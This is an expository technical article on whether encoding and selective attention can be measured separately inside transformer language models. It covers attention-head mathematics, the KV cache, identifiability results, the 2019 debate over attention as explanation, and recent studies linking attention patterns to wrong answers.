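# Measuring selective attention separately from input processing in language models

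## What encoding and selection mean in a transformer

Selective attention is the ability to concentrate on information that matters for a current goal and ignore the rest. Psychologists distinguish it from perception, which is taking in and processing the input. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) also lists perception and attention as separate faculties to test in an AI system, and counts a language model's intake of text as a kind of perception. But a language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and its internals may not divide the way human psychology does. To find out whether they do, we need to know what each operation would be inside the model and what would count as measuring one without the other.

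In people, encoding can happen without selection, as when a person registers a sound but ignores it. In the 1950s Colin Cherry played a different stream of speech into each ear and had listeners repeat one of the streams aloud. Moray later slipped the listener's own name into the ignored ear. *The cocktail-party problem revisited* (Bronkhorst, 2015) recounts that when Wood and Cowan repeated Moray's experiment, about a third of the listeners recalled hearing their name. Only those listeners stumbled or fell behind in the seconds after the name. Apparently, some processing of the ignored speech triggered the switch of attention.

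Psychologists have disagreed about how much processing ignored input receives. In Broadbent's theory of early selection (1958), a filter picks out a message by physical features, such as its pitch or the ear it arrives at, and blocks other messages before the listener works out their meaning. In Treisman's attenuation theory, the filter weakens the ignored message, so an important word can still get through. Deutsch and Deutsch (1963), in *Attention*, proposed late selection, in which every message gets the same full analysis before one is selected by importance.

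Price and Moncrieff (2021) warn in *Defining the Role of Attention in Hierarchical Auditory Processing* that clinicians can mistake a fault of attention for a fault of hearing, since either can leave a person unable to follow speech in a noisy room. When a language model misses a fact in a long document, the cause is similarly unclear. The model may never have built a usable representation of the fact, or it may have built one but drawn on something else.

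In a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, "attention" is a formula for averaging vectors, not the ability psychologists mean by the word. The model applies this formula in every layer, whether or not the input contains anything to ignore. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, argues that the transformer's version resembles biological attention less than earlier versions did. In older translation systems, one network encoded the sentence, and a second network weighted the finished encodings by their relevance to the next word of the translation. A transformer uses attention to build the encodings themselves, so that the encoding of each word draws on other words in the text. The closest psychological analogue Lindsay offers is priming, in which an earlier stimulus alters the processing of a later one.

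*Encoding* means turning input tokens into internal vectors that carry information about the tokens and their context. *Selection* means giving some encoded tokens more influence than others on a later computation, or ignoring some of them. A transformer uses the attention formula for both, so the word "attention" cannot distinguish them.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a learned vector for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. Each position then has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added.

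A layer's two main parts are its attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). The heads move information between positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, uses vectors of 12,288 numbers and has 96 heads in every layer (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*).

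Chedid also gives an example that shows why positions need to exchange information: "The scientist placed the sample in the refrigerator because it needed cooling." The starting vector for "it" is the same in every text, apart from position. For the model to represent what "it" refers to here, some head has to select information from "sample" rather than "refrigerator", and adding that information improves the encoding of "it".

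The head does this with three vectors, which it computes from the residual stream $h$ by multiplying it with three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

The query $q_i$ stands for the information sought at position $i$. The key $k_j$ is what position $j$ offers for matching, and the value $v_j$ is what it passes on if the head attends to it. The head multiplies query and key component by component and adds up the products, which gives a single number, and it divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components, to keep the scale steady. The result is the attention score. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

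$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}$$

At position $i$, the weights on positions up to $i$ are positive and sum to one. A rule called the causal mask gives later positions a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model in training could use the token it is supposed to predict.

Finally the head averages the values by these weights and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream with a fourth matrix, $W_O$. Since matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, one can apply $W_O$ to each value first:

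$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

This sum is the head's whole output at position $i$. Each term is one token's contribution, which is a weight computed from queries and keys multiplied by a transformed value, $W_O v_j$. Because the weight and the value are separate factors, it may be possible to measure selection apart from encoding, although the next layer complicates this.

### The KV cache

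A model first processes all positions in the prompt in parallel, with a causal mask that prevents each position from drawing on later ones. It then generates the reply one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input. Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the reply grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache. For each new token, the model computes only that token's query, key and value, then compares the query with the stored keys.

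Storing a key and value for every token takes memory that grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes. The same work contrasts transformers with state-space models, which compress the whole history into a state of fixed size. Later steps cannot recover detail that the compression drops. In a transformer, a token that receives almost no weight at one step still has its key and value in the cache, and another head or a later token may weight it heavily. The cache is an imperfect record, because keys and values are projections and systems often store them at reduced precision.

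The cache also provides a natural case of fixed encoding. If a document comes before a question about it, the stored keys and values for the document are the same whatever the question is, so any difference between the answers to two questions must arise at the question or after it. If the question comes first, the heads can mix it into the encoding of every document token, so the difference can also arise in the document's encoding. These two orders loosely resemble late and early selection, respectively, though putting the question first does not prevent the model from fully processing the document.

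This qualifies Lindsay's point that self-attention has no obvious top-down component, meaning nothing driven by the needs of whatever produces the output. Her point fits a network that only encodes a sentence, but in a model that reads a question and then answers it, the queries at the question's positions can carry information about what the task requires.

### One head in numbers

This example uses the text "Definitely not Paris", with one token per word, and a single head at the last position. The scores and the lengths of the transformed values below are invented.

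| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 2.77 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Paris | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| not | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The exponentials sum to 20, so "Definitely" gets 16/20 of the weight. But its transformed value is so short that it adds only 0.08 to the output, while "Paris" adds 0.30 with less than a fifth of the weight.

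Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this way of measuring contributions in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and found real cases of the mismatch. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an earlier transformer without a causal mask, which inserts a separator marker after each paragraph. The separators received very large weights but contributed little. Across heads and passages, separators with higher weights tended to have shorter transformed values (a rank correlation of −0.69). The invented numbers exaggerate how much lengths usually vary. In an average BERT head, the lengths typically differed from their mean by about 22%, though in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

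"Definitely" still affects the head's output, even though its own contribution is small. If an experimenter blocks the head from attending to it, the softmax divides all the weight between the other two tokens, with 0.75 going to "Paris" and 0.25 to "not". Their contributions increase fivefold, to 1.50 and 0.25. "Definitely" had reduced these contributions by absorbing weight, similar to an attention sink (a token, often the first, that receives a lot of attention from many positions regardless of its meaning).

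The effect of the head's output on the answer also depends on the readout, the later steps that turn the gathered information into an answer. Suppose that the readout, when it chooses between "yes" and "no", responds to only one direction in the residual stream, and that only the contribution of "not" has a component along that direction. Deleting the contribution of "Paris" would then change the head's output considerably without changing the answer, while deleting that of "not", the smallest of the three, could flip the answer.

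People use "attends to" for any of these quantities, and in this example each is largest for a different word. The *weight* is largest for "Definitely", the *contribution* for "Paris", and the *influence on the answer* for "not". Influence on the answer is how much the output changes when we change what the model takes from a token.

Chedid uses probabilities to make a similar point, that the effect of a weight depends on how much the things being weighted differ. Suppose a forecaster gives one explanation a weight of 0.95 and a rival 0.05. If the next word has probability 0.70 under the first and 0.69 under the rival, the average is 0.6995, and moving weight between them hardly changes it. But if the word has probability 0 under the first and 0.8 under the rival, its overall probability is 4%, all of it from the rival.

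A token can also influence the output by changing where heads attend, rather than through the information they carry from it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Their method freezes the attention weights at their values from the original run and traces what flows through the heads given those weights. In the resulting graph, the word "National" had minimal influence on the answer. They suspect that it acts mainly by shaping where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

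### When the two count as separately measurable

Encoding and selection can be measured separately if an experimenter can change one while holding the other fixed, and if each change has its own predictable effect on behaviour.

Suppose a prompt says that Anna has the key and Ben has the map, then asks who has the key. The statement about Anna is the target, the part of the input that the task requires, and the statement about Ben is a distractor. If an experimenter shifts attention weight from Anna to Ben without changing any values, the answer should change to "Ben". If the experimenter instead keeps the weights fixed and replaces the value at Anna's position with one taken from a text about Clara, the answer should change to "Clara", a name that is not in the prompt. If both changes only make "Anna" a less likely answer, the experimenter has learned little about whether attention weights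 and values have different functions.

For a single head, the effect of shifting weight follows from the formula. Chedid works it out: moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from source 2 to source 1, with the values fixed, changes the averaged value by

$$\Delta z = \delta\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

If the two values are equal, shifting attention between them has no effect, however large the shift. An experiment that shifts attention and finds no effect therefore does not by itself show that selection plays no role, because it may have shifted attention between tokens with the same content.

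*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which compares transformers with the brain, contends that ordinary self-attention has no separable gate, because its weights rank tokens inside the same operation that retrieves their information, and no independent circuit can withhold or release that information. This is a fair description of the architecture, but the test requires only two quantities that an experimenter can set independently, and a head has them in its weights and its values. Similarly, according to *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), neuroscientists study how attention signals modulate early brain regions separately from how the brain generates those signals. Freezing a model's attention weights allows the same separation in a transformer, so that what determines the weights can be investigated later.

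Encoding and selection are harder to separate in a whole model than in one head. What a head selects in one layer becomes part of the encoding that the next layer receives. The same residual stream also supplies both keys and values, so changing the content at a position usually changes its attention scores too, and the algebra only partly separates the two. Anyone who claims to have held encoding or selection fixed therefore needs to specify the layer and positions where they did so.

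Fully separating encoding from selection also requires access to the model's internals. A researcher with that access can overwrite a weight or a value directly, while someone who sees only the answers has to rely on the choice of tasks. Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge systems by what they accomplish rather than how, and they want tasks that isolate each faculty. Researchers can partly separate encoding from selection by checking that the model answers correctly when the target stands alone, and then adding a distractor. If the model then fails, the problem seems to be selection, but a distractor that comes before the target can also change how the target is encoded, so researchers can't tell from the answer alone which of the two went wrong.

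## How far the mathematics separates selection from content

In the output of a single head, each token's contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a transformed value. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built the strongest case for treating these two factors as separate operations. They pointed out that a head's four learned matrices only ever act in two pairs:

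$$s_{ij} = \frac{h_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, h_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, h_j$$

The query-key product, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines how strongly each position attends to each earlier one. The value-output product, $W_O W_V$, determines what a position contributes when another position attends to it. The two products share no parameters, so replacing one does not alter the other. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of tokens "completely separable" from the information the head moves.

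If we run a model once to record all its attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen, each head's output in the second run is linear in the value vectors. Doubling a value vector doubles its contribution, and the effects of changing two value vectors add up. In a model built only from attention layers, this linearity extends to the next-token scores if we ignore layer normalisation, a rescaling step. In a full transformer it ends at the first MLP, and MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard model's parameters.

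The factorisation also means that a token has the same transformed value for every later position, and only its weight depends on which position attends to it. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in small trained models with one attention layer. For example, a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The query-key product makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the value-output product makes "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". These errors were very common in the models' weights, which suggests that the factorisation limits what a head can compute.

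### Recovering the two parts from outputs

Selection and content also leave different traces in a model's outputs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, consider a model with one attention layer whose weights nobody can see. They feed it a slightly altered copy of a token vector $q$, followed by $m$ exact copies of $q$. If the layer has one head, the altered token changes the output, compared with $q$ alone, by

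$$R(m) = \frac{r}{m+r}\,c$$

Here $c$ is the difference in content between the altered token and $q$, and $r$ is the exponential of the difference in their scores. The fraction is the attention weight on the altered token. Extra copies of $q$ lower this weight but do not affect $c$.

Suppose the output changes by 7.5 with one copy and by 6 with two. Then $r$ must be 3 and $c$ must be 10. The values $r = 1$ and $c = 15$ also fit the first measurement, but with them the change for two copies would be 5.

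With several heads, the changes add up. Kim and Kim separate them by using more copies, then use further queries to determine which measurements belong to the same head. They prove that this recovers each head's query-key matrix and value vector, except when heads have identical query-key matrices. Those heads always assign the same weights, so only the sum of their value vectors affects the output, and the method merges them.

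For $H$ heads and vectors of $d$ numbers, the method takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, or about 58 billion for a layer the size of GPT-3's. It also requires exact outputs and arbitrary input vectors, while a deployed model accepts only tokens from its vocabulary. The method proves that selection and content are distinguishable in one layer, but it is not a practical way to measure them.

### Earlier content shapes later selection

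Queries, keys and values all come from the same residual stream, so the content that one layer passes on can change what the next layer selects. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition when it works through the queries and K-composition when it works through the keys. In V-composition, a later head passes on information that an earlier head moved, and the two heads together behave like a single head.

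The main example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has appeared before. Suppose "Anna Smith" occurs early in a text and "Anna" occurs again later. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about the first "Anna" into the position of "Smith". The induction head's key at "Smith" therefore matches its query at the second "Anna", so the head attends to "Smith" and makes it more likely as the next token. If an experimenter removed the copied information, the induction head would attend elsewhere, even though its own matrices were unchanged.

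In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, K-composition of this kind was important, and V-composition made little difference. They later discovered that a software bug had hidden some of the composition. In the corrected analysis, two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, gives an exact formula for this entanglement in a simplified model: a stack of single-head attention layers with no causal mask, MLPs or residual connections. In terms of the original input, the score matrix of the second layer is

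$$M_2 = V_1^\top A_2 V_1$$

where $A_2$ is that layer's own query-key matrix and $V_1$ is the first layer's value matrix. For deeper layers, the product of all earlier value matrices takes the place of $V_1$.

Konda proved that, for almost all parameter settings, the model's input-output behaviour determines all of these effective score matrices, along with one matrix that combines all the value matrices. It does not determine $V_1$ and $A_2$ separately, because a change of coordinates between the layers can change both without changing $M_2$. Anything we learn from behaviour about selection in a later layer therefore also reflects the value matrices of earlier layers.

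Evidence of a layer's score matrix in the output also gets weaker with depth. Konda considers derivatives of the output near an input of all zeros. In a one-layer softmax model, the score matrix first appears in the third-order derivatives. In models with two, three and four layers, the last layer's score matrix first appears at orders 7, 19 and 55, because repeated averaging makes the token vectors more alike and later layers select among vectors that differ less. In the extreme case, if a layer makes all the token vectors identical, the attention weights in later layers have no effect on the output. Residual connections in real transformers counteract the averaging, so the loss of sensitivity may be much less severe there.

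### Different weights can give the same output

Changing the attention weights can leave a head's output unchanged even when the tokens differ. Suppose three tokens have transformed values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) give an output of (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of (0, 0, 1). The two sets of weights select entirely different tokens, but later layers receive only the head's output, so they behave the same way in both cases.

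Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that long texts always allow this. Suppose a head draws on $n$ tokens. Stack their transformed values as the rows of a matrix $T$, and write the weights at one position as a row vector $a$, so that the output is $aT$. We want a change $b$ in the weights that leaves the output as it was:

$$(a + b)\,T = aT, \quad \text{which requires} \quad bT = 0$$

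The entries of $b$ must also sum to zero, so that the new weights still sum to one. Each transformed value comes from a value vector with only $d_v$ numbers, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$. The condition $bT = 0$ therefore puts at most $d_v$ independent constraints on the $n$ entries of $b$, and the condition on the sum adds at most one more. The number of independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output is thus at least

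$$n - d_v - 1$$

Because softmax weights are all positive, a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 free directions for every head at every position. (The three-token example has one free direction even though the formula guarantees none, because the third value lies halfway between the other two.) The possible steps are smaller when a head concentrates on a few tokens, because a weight close to zero can hardly fall any further.

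This is compatible with Kim and Kim's result, because they recover a head's matrices from its behaviour on many inputs, while Brunner and colleagues ask which attention weights produced one output on one input. Anyone with access to the model can record those weights directly, but they are hard to interpret because large parts of a weight pattern may make no difference to the output.

Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect. In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and they correlate less as texts get longer. Raw attention to separator markers peaks in the middle layers, but effective attention has no such peak, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators contribute little.

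However, effective attention doesn't show which tokens the head selected. In the three-token example, both weight patterns reduce to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so every token gets an equal share, including the ones the head ignored. Effective weights can also be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers "efficient" attention weights as an alternative, and these remain a probability distribution.

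In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that a head could never produce many of these alternative weights, because its weights have to come from queries and keys. Each score is the dot product of two vectors with $d_k$ numbers, so the matrix of scores for all pairs of positions has a rank of at most $d_k$.

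To test how much this matters, they trained a small classifier on film reviews. They then took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, built 1,000 alternative weight tables that left the head's output unchanged. All of these would have required a full-rank score table, but the head can only produce score tables of rank 64 or less.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because the alternatives were generated at random and a random table almost always has full rank. Special alternatives within the limit may still exist, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that weights can still be non-unique. They suggest using smaller keys, which narrow the range of weights that a head can produce. Smaller keys did not reduce accuracy on film reviews, where the classifier was right 88% of the time with keys of a single number and 80% with the usual 64.

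If the keys stay fixed along with the values, the attention weights have much less freedom to vary. Only the query can change at a given position, and in BERT it has 64 numbers, as many as the weighted average of the values, so any small change in the query will generally change the output. But an experimenter who overwrites the attention weights directly does not face these limits, and can easily make a large change that has no effect on the output.

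### When the two parts trade roles

So far, the query-key product has stood for selection and the value-output product for content. Trained heads often work this way. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be mostly copying, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. But the formula doesn't require this separation. If one token has a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0, the head's output equals the attention weight on that token, so the weight itself is the content.

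Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, built two designs for a small model and proved that they give identical outputs, although they store a lookup table in different places. The input is a sequence of categories, such as 1, 3, 2, 2, and the model has to look up a number in the table for each pair of neighbours. In one design, the query-key product picks out the preceding position, and the value matrix contains the table. In the other, the query-key product contains the table and computes an entry for every pair of positions, the value matrix handles only position information, and a later step keeps the entries for neighbours.

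They also trained models on this task, with ten categories and sequences of 50. When they restricted the queries and keys to the categories, the query-key product became a scaled copy of the table. When they did not constrain the design, the models learned a combination of the two and reached a lower error than when pushed towards a single design.

These models had no softmax, so an attention weight could be any number. Softmax makes it harder to use the weights as a lookup table because they have to be positive and sum to one, but Shin and Matzinger sketch how this could still work for some tables. Their experiments are too different from a full language model to show how often weights and values swap roles in real heads. They do show that a researcher needs to check what a head's weights and values are doing before labelling one "selection" and the other "content".

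The value-output product can also contribute to selection. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined ten models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They measured how much each of 800 words shifted a model's answers to 150 questions. Specific words, such as the names of famous people, shifted the answers more than vague ones. The vectors for these informative words also lined up better with the directions that the value-output product amplifies, so they contributed more strongly to other positions.

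This is selection by the definition used here, because it gives some tokens more influence than others. But a token's transformed value is the same for every position that attends to it, so this kind of selection can't vary with the query. If a single head draws on different tokens for different queries, the difference has to come from its attention weights.

### Ignoring a token completely

Softmax gives every available token a positive weight, so a head cannot fully ignore any of them, except when a computer rounds a tiny weight to zero. One small weight is usually harmless, but many can add up. A distractor whose score is 10 below the target's gets about 1/22,000 of the target's weight, but 100,000 such distractors reduce the target's share of the attention to about 18%. A score alone is a poor measure of selection because its effect depends on the other scores for the same query. Adding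 the same amount to all the scores for a query leaves the weights unchanged.

Selecting several tokens at once is also imprecise. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports a geometric test of whether the tokens that GPT-2's attention heads weight most highly remain distinguishable from the rest. The proportion of selected tokens that passed fell as the selected set grew to about 16 tokens, then levelled off between 70% and 85%.

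Another problem arises when a head should pass on nothing, because its weights must still sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) analyses a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. It proves that a single softmax layer can solve this task almost perfectly only by placing nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without the trigger. If the layer put that weight on ordinary tokens instead, their transformed values would have to be close to zero to give a zero output, but the layer needs those values intact to compute the average at the trigger.

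For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink forms in at least one layer, at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights can be exactly zero and need not sum to one, can solve the task without a sink. Ran-Milo also trained models with each kind of attention, and sinks developed only in those with softmax. He cites a head in a real model, Google's Gemma 7B, that fits this pattern. It responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. To pass on nothing, a head thus needs both weights that concentrate on the sink and a transformed value near zero there.

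A model may also discard information after a head has read it. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some MLP neurons and attention heads seem to read information from the residual stream and write back its negative, which would delete it. They suspect this frees up space for later layers, though some of the deletion may depend on context. Their evidence comes from patterns in the model's parameters, and they call it only a hint. If they are right, a token can have a large attention weight and a large contribution in one layer and still have little influence on the answer.

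### When the question follows the text

The separation is exact when a document comes before a question about it, because the causal mask keeps the document's part of the KV cache the same for every question. To prove this, suppose the document occupies positions 1 to $n$. Before the first layer, the vector at each of these positions depends only on the token and its position. Within a layer, the attention heads at position $i$ use only the vectors at positions up to $i$, and the MLP uses only the vector at position $i$. So if the document's vectors do not depend on the question before a layer, they do not depend on it afterwards either. By induction, this holds at every layer.

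At a position $i$ in the question or the answer, each head's output then splits into two sums:

$$o_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \le n} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j}_{\text{from the document}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{n < j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j}_{\text{from the question and answer}}$$

A new question can change the document's sum only through the weights, because the transformed values in it are fixed. This holds for every head in every layer. Earlier heads may have mixed the document's vectors with one another, but they did so in the same way for every question. All selection specific to the question therefore happens at the question or later.

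The separation does not extend to the second sum. After the first layer, the vectors at the question's positions contain information that heads have selected from the document. Later heads can select from those positions, so encoding and selection are mixed again there. Because a document usually has more tokens than a value has numbers, a researcher can't work out the weights from a head's output and has to record them directly.

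A fixed encoding can be incomplete. Heads also select while the model processes the document, before any question appears, and they may fail to build a usable representation of a detail needed to answer a later question. Chedid similarly separates prediction error caused by information missing from a representation from error caused by how the final prediction step uses that representation. Because the cache does not change when the question arrives, a representation missing from it is an encoding fault, regardless of which question exposes it.

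The guarantee also depends on keeping everything before the document the same. An instruction there can affect the document's keys and values, as can anything that shifts the document's position. BERT has no causal mask, so the argument does not apply to it, whether the question comes before or after the document. Behavioural tests are needed to determine whether a model with a causal mask answers better when the question comes first.

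## What attention weights show and what they leave out

Anyone who can run an open model can record its attention weights for every head and position. On a heat map, the weights seem to show what the model is concentrating on. In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output, and their experiments are still the best introduction to what we can learn about selection from the weights.

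### The 2019 dispute

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

"Attention is not Explanation" mainly tested BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer. The tasks included classifying film reviews as positive or negative, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

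To check the first condition, they measured each word's importance by deleting it and seeing how the prediction changed, and separately by using gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. They then compared the importance rankings with the attention ranking using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between gradients and attention averaged only 0.37 on long film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. The two measures of importance agreed better with each other than with attention.

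For the second condition, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they very often found some. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but an alternative set of weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the review's words typically changed the prediction by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

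The encoder probably explains part of this. A BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer sees them, so the vector for "was" can carry information about the rest of the review. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that transforms each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention weights show which encoded vectors a model drew on, and they are a better guide to which words it drew on when each vector contains little information about other words.

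Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on word importance but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights by hand, separately for each text, which cut the link to the part of the model that computes them. A two-way classifier also reduces a review of about 179 words to a single number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights lead to the same number. (Brunner and colleagues' free directions are a more general form of this problem.)

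Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first gave every word the same weight, because interpreting attention is of little use if the model doesn't need it. This lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.964 to only 0.960 on news topics, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They also trained eight copies of each model with different random starting values. The copies already had quite different attention patterns for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative patterns Jain and Wallace reported for those patients less striking.

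Next, they took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours. If the weights contain general information about which words matter, they should help this network too. Finally, they trained complete new models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They found such models, but the weights were closer to the original's than those Jain and Wallace had constructed by hand. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores with each set of weights.

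| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks. The alternatives worked equally well on the anaemia task but much worse on the other three, so for those three they were worse accounts of which words matter.

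Jain and Wallace used "explanation" to mean the reason the model made its prediction, so "waste" and "was" could not both be the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter used it to mean one plausible account of possibly several. Both sides could probably accept the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) that attention weights are not the one true account of how inputs lead to outputs, but that the experiments did not show that the weights explain nothing.

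*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* later narrowed the disagreement. It compared original and adversarial weights after reducing both to their "efficient" form, which is meant to discard differences that do not affect the output. When the predictions were close, the efficient weights were close too. Much of the difference between these rival explanations may therefore have had no effect on the output.

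Neither side's results carry over directly to today's language models. In the 2019 classifiers, all information about the text passed through one weighted average, whereas a transformer has many heads in every layer and a residual stream that carries information past all of them. The classifiers also used a recurrent network to mix the words before attention weighted them. Attention does much of this mixing in a transformer, so only some of its weights select information for the answer. Finally, most of the classifiers chose between two answers, while a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that predictions on Jain and Wallace's news questions, which had more possible answers, were much harder to manipulate by shuffling the weights.

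The way a model computes its attention scores may also matter. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information each word's vector held about the output. Attention weights tracked this information better when a small network computed the scores than when the model used the scaled dot product that transformers use. But they did not test any transformers, and Jain and Wallace had found similar results with both methods.

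### Attention and wrong answers

More recently, researchers have compared attention in transformers between right and wrong answers. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, easy arithmetic questions with irrelevant details added. For example, a question about how many animals someone has might also mention the probability that the cat has a certain weight. The model attended much more to the irrelevant text while producing wrong answers than while producing right ones.

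Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, used prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true, but models often answer no when X is false. For false claims, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of attention from the prompt's last token that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In all ten, the claim received a larger share when the model went on to answer wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine, and remained so when they controlled for the length of the claim.

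Both results fit the idea that attending to the wrong text causes errors, but we would see the same correlation if the errors caused the attention. Lee and colleagues' model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If it mistakenly starts calculating with the cat's weight, it will probably keep attending to that number at later steps, which raises the average attention to the distractor for wrong answers. Lee and colleagues also note that a model may attend to a distractor to identify and dismiss it.

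Nguyen and Salim measured attention before the model had written anything, so its written reasoning could not have affected the result. But a common cause could still explain both the attention and the wrong answers. Their other evidence suggests that the models often misread the question as asking whether X is true. A model checking X has a reason to attend to it, and will answer no if X is false. On false claims, models were right in 25% of the replies where they checked the facts, compared with 76% of other replies. When Nguyen and Salim artificially reduced attention to the claim, only one of the ten models clearly improved.

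The average over all heads and layers is also hard to interpret. Because a head's weights sum to one, the claim's share can rise simply because another share falls. If some heads normally put nearly all their weight on the first token but spread it out when a question is confusing, the claim will get more attention even if no head attends to it in particular.

A text can also receive a lot of attention and have no visible effect. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on 50 tasks with a tool that always failed. After repeated failures, they inserted one of five messages, then recorded how much attention it received and whether the model gave up on the task.

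| Message | Share of attention | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, words scrambled | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention, but the model abandoned no more tasks with it than with no message. Santana and Vico conclude that attention follows surprising wording. Comparing the scrambled message with its readable original supports this, because both contain the same words. But length would explain the order of the four readable messages by attention equally well, since they have 24, 30, 36 and 42 words.

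Santana and Vico recorded attention only in the last of the model's eight full-attention layers, and only for the 36 tasks in which all five messages appeared. Attention in other layers may have predicted behaviour better. Still, their results show that a very large share of attention in a late layer can go to text that has no measurable effect on the model's behaviour.

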